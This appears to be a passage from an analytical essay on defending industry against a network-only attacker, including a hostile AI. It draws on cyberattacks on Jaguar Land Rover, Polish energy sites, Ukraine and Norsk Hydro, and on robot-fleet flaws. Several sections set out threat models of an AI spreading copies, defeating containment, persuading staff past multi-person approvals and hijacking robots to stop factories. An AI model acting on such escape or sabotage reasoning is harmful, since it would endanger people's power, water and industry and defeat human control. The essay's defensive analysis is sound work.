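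The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had a much longer stoppage in 2025. JLR (2025) announced the attack on 2 September and responded by shutting down all its global systems. TopAuto's *Luxury carmaker extends factory shutdown* lists affected sites in Britain, Slovakia, India and Brazil. The Slovak plant is about 900 miles from JLR's main factory at Solihull, near Birmingham, and American planners in 1951 had thought eight miles was enough to separate two targets. But the plants shared systems, and JLR probably could not tell at first which systems were safe to use.

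The order in which JLR's plants restarted also shows how much they relied on a few sites. When the company began to reopen on 8 October, it first restarted engine and battery production and a logistics centre at Solihull that supplies parts to its factories around the world (JLR, 2025). Car production in Slovakia followed. Having assembly plants in several countries had not removed the chokepoint at the logistics centre.

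According to JLR (2026), production returned to normal in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the shutdown. Soviet workers took about four months to rebuild the burned-out car works at Gorky. JLR's recovery took more than half as long, although the attack is not known to have wrecked any machinery. The British plants together normally build about 1,000 cars a day, so five weeks without production would have meant roughly 25,000 fewer cars.

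The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost more than 5,000 organisations a total of £1.9 billion, mostly through lost output at JLR and its suppliers (Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) notes that the estimate is based on public data, not JLR's production records. Official statistics suggest a loss of the same order of magnitude. A British Treasury minister told Parliament that the fall in car making had cut the country's September output by 0.17% (Rigby (2026), in *Cybercrime*).

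Most of those 5,000 organisations had no intruder in their networks. Suppliers stopped work because their customer had stopped, and some small firms sold to almost nobody else. Thousands of workshops with separate computers can therefore share a weakness if they all depend on orders from one company.

### Thirty small power plants

Electricity is a better test of dispersal because wind and solar power already come from many small sites. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer-security team, found that the farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. Even if all of them had stopped, the national grid would have remained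 stable.

The grid was safe because the farms supplied a small share of its power, not because they were far apart. It could have lost a single plant with the same total output about as easily. Scattering the farms did not stop the attackers from reaching 30 sites on one day, which is how it could have helped.

The sites were too alike. Most of the farms used the same make of controller, and all used the same make of a smaller communications device. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse settings across sites. CERT Polska found signs that the attackers had automated at least part of the damage, so $c$, the extra work for each farm, was probably small. Some operators' computers escaped because their settings differed from the usual ones.

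The large heat and power plant fared better because its security software detected and blocked the final attack, although the attackers may have been in its network on and off since March. Small sites can seldom afford such defences. Dragos, a security firm that took part in the response, reports in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) that scattered energy sites have tight budgets, rely heavily on remote connections and often fall below the size at which security regulations apply. A concentrated industry gives an attacker fewer targets, but each can pay for more protection.

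Dragos thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attackers in Poland belonged to a group that had earlier cut off power in Ukraine by attacking control centres and a substation. If so, the group caused blackouts when it attacked a few central sites in Ukraine, but not when it attacked thirty scattered sites in Poland. This is some evidence that dispersal helps, although the attackers may have known less about the Polish sites. Dragos warns that they could have done more if they had known each site better or had access to more of them.

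### Stopping a plant and wrecking it

All these attacks did far more to stop work than to destroy equipment. In Poland the attackers disabled some control equipment beyond repair, The Record reports, but the turbines and solar panels survived. CERT Polska says that publicly reported attacks have rarely affected physical industrial equipment. A company can often replace a controller in days if it has a spare, while a new large transformer or turbine may take more than a year to arrive.

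A few attacks have done lasting damage. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines within months. The attack took years to prepare, and *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that the malware's makers had practised on centrifuges of the same type. Most of this enormous effort to attack one site would have been useless against a steelworks.

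The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for such modest results in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. They work through other people's systems, which they have to study while staying hidden. Finding a way to do serious damage takes longer, and attempting it raises the risk that the victim will notice or that the system will react unexpectedly.

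Much of his evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A technically more ambitious attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to damage grid equipment but failed through their own mistakes. The NotPetya malware spread fast and did great harm, but nobody controlled where it went, and it spread back into Russian companies.

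Lohn similarly reports that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, and that Russia's preference for conventional weapons in Ukraine supports them to some extent. However, past attacks reflect what attackers wanted as well as what they could do. Criminals want a ransom, and a victim whose factory has been destroyed has less reason to pay. Governments may hold back their most destructive methods for fear of retaliation. An AI that wanted to stop human industry might have neither reason to hold back, so the rarity of physical destruction so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

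### Which limits would AI remove?

A shortage of skilled people is one of the things that slow attackers down. Suppose doing lasting damage takes 500 hours of study at each site, on top of the 1,000 hours to learn the common set-up. A hundred sites then take 51,000 hours. Twenty-five specialists working 40 hours a week would need almost a year. A thousand copies of an AI, each working as fast as one specialist, could finish in a little over two days if they could divide the work perfectly.

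The work could not be divided perfectly, because some of the time goes on waiting for the plant. Drawings of an old factory are often out of date, and engineers make changes they never write down. An attacker has to learn about these by watching how the equipment behaves, which takes longer if a machine runs only once a week. Experimenting on a working plant may alert its operators. A simulation avoids that risk, but is only as good as the attacker's information about the plant.

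The equipment itself also limits the damage. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a motor cannot turn faster than its power supply allows. However intelligent it is, an AI cannot override these limits through data alone. But many safeguards are software, and the wrong commands can make some machines destroy themselves. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory ruined a large diesel generator this way. Whether an AI could wreck a plant may therefore depend less on the AI's skill than on whether the plant's last safeguard is mechanical or software.

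CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on another Polish plant in which both kinds of limit mattered. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers studied its network for a week, then stopped its steam turbine and water treatment at about 7 a.m. They failed to connect to some of the motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. An AI could have studied the plant more thoroughly, and a hundred others in the same week. But the attackers stopped the turbine without wrecking it, and the operators began restoring the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network. Customers never lost heat or power.

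AI would therefore probably let an attacker stop more plants at once before it let them do much more damage to each. This is still a serious danger because repair crews are limited, so a stoppage that would be short at a single site could be long if it hit a whole industry.

Such an AI would also have less need than a government to control its attacks. Russia had reasons to regret that NotPetya reached Russian firms. An AI that wanted to stop industry everywhere would not mind an attack spreading between countries, unless the attack cut off electricity or spare parts that the AI itself needed. Maschmeyer's trilemma would be less of an obstacle because the AI could give up control in return for speed and damage.

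Defenders will have AI too. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help. He lists the time attacks take as an advantage for defenders, and weaknesses built into whole systems as an advantage for attackers. Readily available expertise from AI would make attacks faster. It would also help defenders find common flaws, and one correction can protect every site that installs it. But a factory may have to stop production to install an update, so attackers could exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

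### More sites, more ways in

Dispersal might even make an industry easier to attack. Scattered plants have to order parts from one another, route deliveries and keep track of unfinished work. Germany's aircraft plants needed extra workers for these tasks. A modern company would do much of this with software and might run the smaller sites remotely to save on staff, and each new connection would give an attacker another possible way in.

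Whether this outweighs the benefit of having more sites depends on what happens after an attacker gets into one of them. Suppose that each site has a 5% chance of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. If $q$ is that chance, the probability that at least one of $n$ sites lets the attacker in is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each site independently has a 5% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 5% with one site, 40% with ten, and 79% with thirty. If the sites are isolated from one another, the expected loss stays at 5% of output, and losing everything becomes very unlikely. But if an intruder in one site can reach all the others, the chance of losing everything rises from 5% with a single factory to 79% with thirty.

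The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant followed this pattern. The attackers broke into a wind farm and reached the plant through a private communications network that the grid operator ran for both sites, rather than through the plant's own internet connection. The two sites were linked this way even though they have little in common as physical targets. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route, and found that many Polish networks were set up in the way that made it possible.

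This shows that dispersed sites can endanger others, but not that they must. The grid operator could have kept its network but blocked the devices on it from contacting one another, as CERT Polska now recommends. Keeping a factory in one place doesn't make it independent of networks either, since a single large plant may have thousands of connected machines and dozens of suppliers with remote access. No one has compared two otherwise similar industries, one scattered and one concentrated, under the same attack.

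The claim is most convincing for serial dispersal, because the sites depend on one another every day. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that failures in complex systems are hard to contain when the parts are tightly coupled and there is little slack. Workshops that exchange parts daily and keep no stocks fit this description well. Factories that each make the whole product can operate with far fewer messages, and a week's supply of parts gives them time to fix a broken ordering system.

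### When dispersal still helps

Against a network-only attacker, the number of different set-ups matters more than the number of sites. For example, a hundred factories might face four attacks. Each attack targets a set-up picked at random and has a 50% chance of stopping every site that uses it. If every factory has a different set-up, they keep about 98% of their output on average. If they are split equally among four set-ups, they keep 59%, the same share as four factories with different set-ups would.

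Buying from two manufacturers does not make sites different enough to protect them. The Polish farms had controllers from two makers, and the attackers damaged both kinds. A second make adds another $F$ hours of work for the attacker, which is a serious obstacle to a small team but a much smaller one to an AI with many copies. Variety also makes the defender's work harder, because each type needs its own spare parts and trained staff. Workshops also become less able to replace one another's output, an ability that served Germany well in 1944.

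Local control helps if a site can carry on safely without outside instructions. The Polish farms lost their links to the grid operators but kept generating electricity, which did not depend on those links. JLR's factories could not carry on, because car production requires information about which parts are coming and what to build with them. Even working robots are useless without it. Dispersing a factory into sites that cannot work without a central computer therefore gives little protection against an attack on that computer.

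Having people on site also shortens repairs. The heat plant's operators could begin restoring its controllers within about half an hour. Many small energy sites have no staff, so someone has to travel to each one. If five crews can each restore one site a day, 30 sites take 6 days and 300 take 60. Splitting an industry into unstaffed sites may therefore lengthen the kind of stoppage that a network-only attacker is best at causing.

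Dispersal is most useful against an attacker that wants to do lasting damage. Old plants differ in their machinery, mechanical safeguards and decades of small alterations, so an attacker that has learned to wreck one may have to begin again at the next. A new programme of dispersal could easily lose this advantage, because the quickest and cheapest way to scatter an industry is to build many copies of one standard plant. An attacker that learned how to wreck one copy would know how to wreck the others.

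## What protects industry from a network-only attacker, if distance does not?

A factory is safe from bombers if they cannot fly there and back. Similarly, it is safe from an attacker that can only send data if no outside data can reach it. Cutting a plant off from outside data is therefore more like moving it out of bombing range than like dispersing industry. Defenders could try to cut off data to a plant, a country or the whole world, but the larger the scale, the harder this is and the more it harms the industry they want to protect.

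### Plants that can run alone

In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, asks operators of essential services to prepare to cut their vital operational technology off from all other networks for three months while still supplying their customers. It also asks them to prepare to rebuild those systems completely, because an intruder may have left something harmful inside before the operator disconnected.

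Its more detailed guide, *CI Fortify* (2026), written with agencies in several allied countries, explains that a plant must be separate before it can be isolated. A plant is separate if its control network shares no switches, servers or other working equipment with office networks. It is isolated if staff have disconnected it and it can still operate. Many control systems depend on office computers for backups, the list of authorised users or the time of day, and may stop working soon after staff disconnect them. The agency therefore recommends a test that disconnects all vital systems together, since testing one at a time can miss such dependencies.

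On 19 March 2019 an attack encrypted computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which had 35,000 employees in 40 countries. In response, the company isolated every plant that day and ran its Norwegian smelters with more manual work, according to BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*. Two days later Hydro reported normal production of energy, alumina and primary metal, but Extruded Solutions, the division that shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, was running at about half its capacity.

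TWinFM reported that the division was back to 70–80% about a week after the attack, although its Building Systems unit was at only 20%. Claims Journal (2019) reported that by early April Building Systems had reached 75% and the other three units about 90%. If the whole division averaged 50% in the first week, 75% in the second and 90% in the third, it lost about six days' output in three weeks. Jaguar Land Rover made no cars for five weeks after it was attacked in 2025.

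The extrusion division had many more plants than the smelting business but did much worse, probably because smelters make a few standard products in a continuous process, while extrusion plants make thousands of different parts to order. A crew can keep a furnace at the right temperature without the company's computers, but it can't make parts for a carmaker without knowing what was ordered. Manual work was also expensive. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian crowns, or $93 million at the time, and its early estimate for the first week was less than half of that.

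Manual operation restored Ukraine's electricity even faster in December 2015. Attackers struck three regional power companies within half an hour and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). They also ruined communications devices at the substations, so the companies could not switch the power back on from their control rooms and changed to manual operation. One company lost 30 substations for three hours, and the longest outages lasted about six.

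The control systems took far longer to repair. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that all three companies were still running under constraints two months later. Customers had power all that time because the breakers still worked and people could operate them. A grid that had replaced its crews with remote control might have had to finish repairing its control systems before it could restore power.

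The value of working by hand is easy to add to the earlier formula for repair time. Suppose a plant can make a share $g$ of its normal output while its computers are down. With $a$ again the daily rate of successful attacks and $r$ the days of repair, its average output is

$$(1 + gar)/(1 + ar)$$

A plant that runs normally for 30 days between attacks and needs 30 days to recover averages 50% of its normal output if it can make nothing by hand. If it can make 80% by hand, it averages 90%. More frequent attacks cannot push the average below 80%, because an attacker that can only send data cannot interfere with a person turning a valve. The fraction of normal output that could be made by hand, $g$, was close to one for Hydro's smelters and, in the first days, about a half for its extrusion plants.

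Isolation has drawbacks even when it works. Staff have to pass on by hand the orders, stock counts and delivery notes that computers used to exchange, and the plant has to keep enough people who know how. An isolated system misses security updates and outside monitoring. People still need to bring in some data, usually on portable drives, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that the drives may be infected and that the machines used to check them may be out of date. A plant isolated for years could therefore become easier to damage when someone does bring something harmful inside.

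Sharing spare parts also works poorly when many plants are attacked at once. If each of a hundred plants has an independent 5% chance each year of needing a new set of controllers, a common store of ten sets would be enough in about 99 years out of 100. But if an attack ruined the controllers at every plant in one night, ninety plants would have to wait for the manufacturer. They would also compete for engineers, fuel and chemicals. To prepare for such an attack, each plant needs its own spares, even though keeping that many would look wasteful in ordinary years.

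Dispersal makes complete isolation harder still. The Directorate accepts that an organisation with widely spread sites may be unable to isolate each one physically, because the sites have to exchange data. An operator with its own cables can reserve some fibres for its control systems. Others have to rent lines, which the agency says they should treat as hostile, encrypting the traffic they carry. Encryption stops an attacker from reading or changing the messages but does not keep the line working, so workshops that depend on one another every day would still be exposed to disruption.

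### Cutting an AI off from what it needs

Isolated plants can keep working while an AI is still free to attack, but a government would also want to stop the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. The list is ordered roughly by how easily people could do without each kind, starting with the easiest.

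Gruetzemacher then divides the measures for containing an AI into three classes. Class 0 measures affect a single facility, as when a developer shuts down a model in its own data centre. In Class 1, authorities close groups of data centres, disrupt networks or disable robots. In Class 2, they shut down power and production over wide areas, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine. Authorities should use a class only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the measure would do. A Class 2 shutdown might save lives, but it could not protect industry, because it would stop the factories, which is what the attacker wanted.

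A government fighting an AI that has copied itself widely is in the position of the Allied bombers, and the AI is in the position of the dispersed industry. Each copy can do the whole job and make more copies. If a government destroys 99% of an AI's thousand copies, ten remain, and if those double every week, there will be more than a thousand again in seven weeks. Gruetzemacher notes that Class 1 works only if the AI depends on equipment the authorities can reach, and that a capable AI may have spread to ordinary people's devices. Restoring the networks before finding the hidden copies would let the AI spread again. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, likewise warn that containment may fail if an AI controls significant resources before anyone notices.

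Gruetzemacher proposes preparing some equipment in advance to keep containment possible. Autonomous robots would need regular cryptographic codes from a system that people control. Each robot's hardware or firmware would check the codes, so an attacker that took over the robot's other software could not keep it running once people stopped issuing them.

This would protect factories from hijacked robots, but it would also give every factory with robots a new shared weakness, because an attacker that stopped the permission system would stop all the robots as their codes ran out. With daily codes, a hijacked robot could do harm for at most a day after people withdrew permission, but the robots in a plant that cut itself off for three months would stop within a day. Codes that lasted three months would let the plant keep working, but hijacked robots could also keep working for up to three months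 after people withdrew permission. Letting each plant issue its own codes by hand would ease the problem, but it would create many more places where someone could steal or misuse them.

Gruetzemacher also wants every large power system to have a physical shut-off that people control and that no attack over a network can bypass. Restarting the system would take two people with physical credentials. This would let a government cut the power to an AI's data centres, but it would not stop an AI from cutting the power to factories. The restart rule might even lengthen a blackout if the people with credentials could not reach the site.

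Gruetzemacher admits that these two proposals are only examples and would need much more technical detail. The framework does not cover how to detect such an AI or confirm that it is out of control, and it barely addresses cooperation between countries, although copies would almost certainly cross borders. It is also unclear which organisation could manage such a large effort. These gaps are serious. For example, a country that shut down its own data centres while its neighbours kept theirs open would suffer most of the harm from the shutdown but get little of the benefit.

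### Three ways to fight an AI everywhere

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone after an AI has spread around the world. None was likely to be reliable, and two would do enormous damage to industry.

One defence is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers. But other computers keep copies of its records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping networks from passing traffic to one another would work better, but it would require control of large providers around the world, most of them probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is infeasible because there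 are more than a thousand exchange points, some 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many private links and satellites.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt it down without the internet. Factories would lose orders, payments and deliveries all at once, and some would lose remote control of their equipment. Plants that had prepared to run on their own would suffer least, so preparing them would also reduce the harm from a shutdown.

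Another measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can induce damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a pulse of at least three-quarters of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment a pulse of that strength would destroy.

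The pulse would probably damage industry more than the AI. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines have none, and long wires pick up more of the pulse. The attack could leave many of the AI's computers intact while wrecking the grid that factories need. Data centres need the grid too, but some have their own generators, and very few steelworks could run on generators of their own. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would be better wherever people can identify them.

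The third measure is to use other AI against the attacker. Some programs, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves as fast as possible to use up the computing power that the attacker needs. Others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but highly speculative. A tightly controlled program may be too limited to beat an AI without such limits, although it could use whole data centres while its opponent had to steal computing time. If people loosened that control, the program might itself become a threat.

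Of the three, a program that only deletes the AI would do the least harm to industry if it worked as intended. Digital vermin would do much more harm, because they would also use up the computing power that factories need for scheduling and control systems. Plants could protect themselves by disconnecting before anyone released the programs, but only if they could run without a network connection.

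### Could a much cleverer AI get through anyway?

Vermeer's pessimism is about fighting an AI that has already spread. Some RAND researchers, whose work Gruetzemacher builds on, are more hopeful about protecting important systems beforehand, even from a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). Geist and Moon (2025) looked for things that even a superintelligent computer could not do, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) proposed basing security on those limits so that defenders would not have to outwit the AI.

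Some limits of this kind are very strong. No amount of intelligence lets an AI send data to a computer that has no way to receive it. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key is nearly as hopeless. Such a key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one.

Closing these routes would force the AI to use methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading someone to help. A plant can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If the AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1%. But one convincing forged order might fool all of them. If a tenth of each person's 10% risk comes from such common causes, the chance rises to about 1.1% under the beta-factor formula. So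 the three people need separate sources of information as well as separate keys.

Human attackers have already got past many safeguards of this kind. Stuxnet reached the centrifuges at Natanz although they were not connected to the internet. A strong key is useless if someone gives it away, and nobody has proved that common ciphers can't be broken by some quicker method. Protecting a country's power stations, waterworks and factories could also take many years, and an AI's abilities might grow much faster. A superintelligence might also invent a kind of attack that nobody had prepared for.

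Despite these difficulties, the attempt seems worthwhile. Training one company's AI to behave well gives no protection from an AI that somebody else has trained badly or deliberately altered. A hand-operated valve protects a plant from either kind of AI and from human attackers. Plants can also install one before researchers agree about what an AI would want.

Safeguards differ in how close they come to a physical limit, and much of the disagreement comes from overlooking this. A valve with no motor is very close to one. A locked control room is less so, because someone can open the door, and a rule that staff must check each order by telephone depends entirely on people. RAND's argument is strong for the valve but weak for the rule. Critics are right that a whole country cannot rely on safeguards as simple as the valve, but industry does not need perfect protection to survive. If an AI could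 still stop a third of the plants, the country would be much poorer, but it could use the other two-thirds to make repairs.

### What to buy instead of new factories

Suppose a country has a hundred identical factories, and an attack stops all of them for 30 days after every 30 days of normal work. Together they produce as much as fifty undisturbed factories. To match the output of ninety, the country could build eighty more of the same kind, or it could equip the original hundred to produce 80% of their normal output by hand during the stoppages. These are the invented figures from the earlier example, but training crews and installing hand controls would usually be much cheaper than building eighty factories.

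Some factories could never reach 80%. A computer-chip plant, for instance, can make almost nothing by hand, because its machines work to tolerances no person could match. For such plants, money is better spent on making repairs faster, with offline copies of all the software, spare controllers on site and regular practice in rebuilding the system. Very expensive machines that take years to replace should also have mechanical safeguards, so that an attack that stops them does not also destroy them.

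Power and water should be protected first, because few factories can work for long without them. Ukraine's experience suggests that a grid can recover within hours if crews can work the breakers by hand. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) also recommends that operators be able to split the grid into separate islands and restore them one at a time. The makers of controllers and other spare parts would come next, since every other plant's recovery depends on them. A planner would then pay factories to hold larger stocks of materials and to rehearse working with every outside connection cut.

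New factories could still be useful if they used different equipment and software from the old ones and could work alone. But a country that already has many plants would get more protection from making those changes at its existing ones.

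## Could an AI reach scattered sites through machines and people already near them?

A hand-operated valve protects a plant from an attacker that can only send data, unless the attacker can reach a nearby robot or person over a network and get them to turn it. The plant's safety then depends on how far it is from the nearest machine the attacker can take over or the nearest person it can persuade, so a factory's location regains some of the importance it had against bombers.

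### What RAND fears from robots

Vermeer and colleagues have this case in mind when they warn about a hostile software update. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. A mobile robot can leave its post, and a dexterous one can use doors, tools and controls made for people. A robot that runs the AI on board can keep going after somebody cuts its connection, which would make one that depends on a distant data centre useless to the attacker.

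In one scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones damage fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads and railways, disrupting about a third of America's container capacity. The attacker needs only the machines already working around one chokepoint, and never has to go near the scattered factories that rely on the ports.

The paper suggests several limits on robots. Makers could use narrower software in the controllers instead of general AI. Robots could accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and wireless signals only from an authorised controller. Regulators could cap speed and strength, and require robots to carry receivers that obey keep-away signals around places such as refineries. The simplest suggestion is to leave out any ability a robot does not need for its job, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm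 than a hacked humanoid.

Each of these limits has a drawback. Updating robots only at the charger makes it harder to hijack a whole fleet at once, but it also delays urgent corrections until each robot returns. A keep-away signal works only if the hijacker cannot switch off the receiver, which is a reason to put such controls in hardware. Anyone who could forge the signal could also stop robots that haven't been hijacked. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few restrictions, if any, would avoid economic loss, and that bans would be hard to enforce. They still want the rules settled early, while designs are cheap to change.

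Their warning assumes that many robots share a flaw and that those robots can do serious damage where they are. Recent events support the first assumption much better than the second.

### How many machines there are, and where

Industrial robots, most of which are arms bolted to the floor, are the most numerous machines inside factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the world's factories had a record 5 million in 2025. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. China had 2,027,000 in 2024, about 44% of the world total, according to an earlier IFR release, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

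Mobile robots are scarcer. IFR (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, such as carts that carry goods around warehouses.

Humanoids come closest to the combination that RAND fears, but estimates of their number vary. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, while TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100, more than 97% of them from Chinese makers. For all of 2026, Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 shipments worldwide, but TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that China alone will make more than 100,000.

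The two counts of shipments differ even more on how humanoids are used. TechNode reports that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 18% to factories and warehouses. Part of the gap may come from robots rented out to perform at events, which could count as either commercial or entertainment. By Counterpoint Research's figures, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while they were installing some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots.

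Driverless taxis are concentrated in a few cities. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publication, counts nearly 6,000 in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones, or about 1,100 per Chinese city on average. Factories in most other places have none nearby. This may change as the number of driverless taxis grows. Malinga (2026), in *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*, reports that the research firm Berg Insight forecasts 1.53 million worldwide by 2036.

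Drones are more common and more widely spread. At the end of 2024, China's aviation regulator had more than two million on its register, and the American regulator had about 800,000, excluding the smallest recreational drones. DJI, the largest manufacturer, estimated that farmers were using about 400,000 agricultural drones. These are among the strongest civilian drones, and they are in the countryside, where a planner might put a workshop to keep it safe.

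### One flaw, one fleet

In February 2026 a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his own robot vacuum with a game controller and found that he had access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. An AI coding assistant helped him, and he reported the flaw instead of using it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). In October he found that what appeared to be another maker's entire active fleet of 68,000 robots was open to takeover, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

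Neither fleet could have stopped a factory. But one man working alone, the first time by accident, gained access to more machines than there are driverless taxis in the United States. The machines were spread across two dozen countries, but this did not protect them, just as it had not protected Maersk's ports.

More capable robots have had similar flaws. In September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in four models made by Unitree, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that an infected robot could take over others nearby without human help. The magazine knew of no earlier major public case involving a commercial humanoid. In August 2026 a researcher published another way to take over one of the same models. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) lists it among recent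 flaws, some of which still have no fix, and mentions a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which can be exploited without touching the machine.

Dispersal helps against a flaw that spreads only between neighbouring robots. Fifty identical robots in one hall could all infect one another, but a robot alone in a distant workshop has no neighbours to infect or be infected by. Dispersal does not help if the flaw is in a central service that every robot contacts, as the vacuum cleaners did.

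Machines can also cause trouble by stopping. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis halted on the roads of Wuhan, stranding passengers and disrupting traffic. Police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) mentions no attacker. China responded by suspending new permits for such vehicles, including those of Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). A blocked road could hurt a factory that keeps only a few hours' supply of parts, even if no machine entered the site.

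### What holds a hijacked fleet back

Batteries limit how far mobile robots can go. Unitree's G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge. At a brisk walking pace of 6 kilometres an hour, it could cover about 12 kilometres, so it could not reach a workshop 50 kilometres away unless it was transported part of the way. Most small drones fly for less than an hour. Driverless taxis can travel hundreds of kilometres, but their operators confine them to areas they have prepared for, and it is unclear how well one would drive elsewhere under an attacker's control. Staff can also cut the power to the chargers and wait for the machines to run down, although some newer humanoids can change their own batteries and would last until the charged spares ran out.

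Strength is another limit. The G1 can lift only two or three kilograms with an arm, so it could not wreck a press or a furnace by force, and even a farm drone carries much less than a military drone built for attack. But a weak robot with good hands could still do damage by setting controls wrongly, and dexterity is improving quickly. TrendForce reports that a Xiaomi robot succeeds at 98% of screw-fitting tasks in a car factory. A 2% failure rate is high for assembly work, but sabotage does not require the same reliability.

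Industrial arms, by contrast, can reach only a few metres, though many are strong enough to lift a car body. An attacker who hijacks one can spoil products, break tools and perhaps damage neighbouring machines, but the arm does not let them reach the next factory. For most of the 5 million, a hijack would be much like any other attack on a plant's operational technology. Recovery could still be slow. If an attack ruined a tenth of the world's industrial robots, replacing them would take about ten months of production at the 2025 rate, and possibly longer because the factories that make robots also use them.

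Makers can often withdraw a dangerous fleet. In November 2026 Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company had already taken the whole fleet off freeways, although one of the two faults still had no final remedy. A maker that notices a hijack early might stop it as quickly. But the maker would need the channel that an attacker would most want to capture, and an attacker that controlled it could block the recall.

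Even a maker in full control may be slow to correct a flaw, because it has to take precautions that an attacker can skip. A specialist told The Edge Singapore that where safety matters, updates usually go out in planned stages with checks in between, because a change can affect how a robot behaves.

Differences between models limit how much one flaw can reach. By Counterpoint Research's count, AgiBot made over 43% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and Unitree 31%, so even a flaw in every AgiBot would leave more than half of them alone. Whether this helps an industry depends on how it distributes the models. Suppose there are four makes of robot, each with an independent 10% chance that an attacker can take over every robot of that make, and that one hijacked robot is enough to stop a site. The probability that at least one make fails is

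$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^4 \approx 0.34$$

| How a hundred equal sites use the four makes | Expected loss of output | Chance of losing every site |
|---|---|---|
| Each site uses one make, 25 sites to a make | 10% | 0.01% |
| Every site uses all four makes | 34% | 34% |

Using different robots at different sites protects the industry, but mixing several kinds within each site makes it more vulnerable. Buying the cheapest robot for each job tends to produce this mix. The example assumes that a single robot can stop a whole site, which is more likely in a small workshop than in a plant with many separate lines.

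### Officials without an off switch

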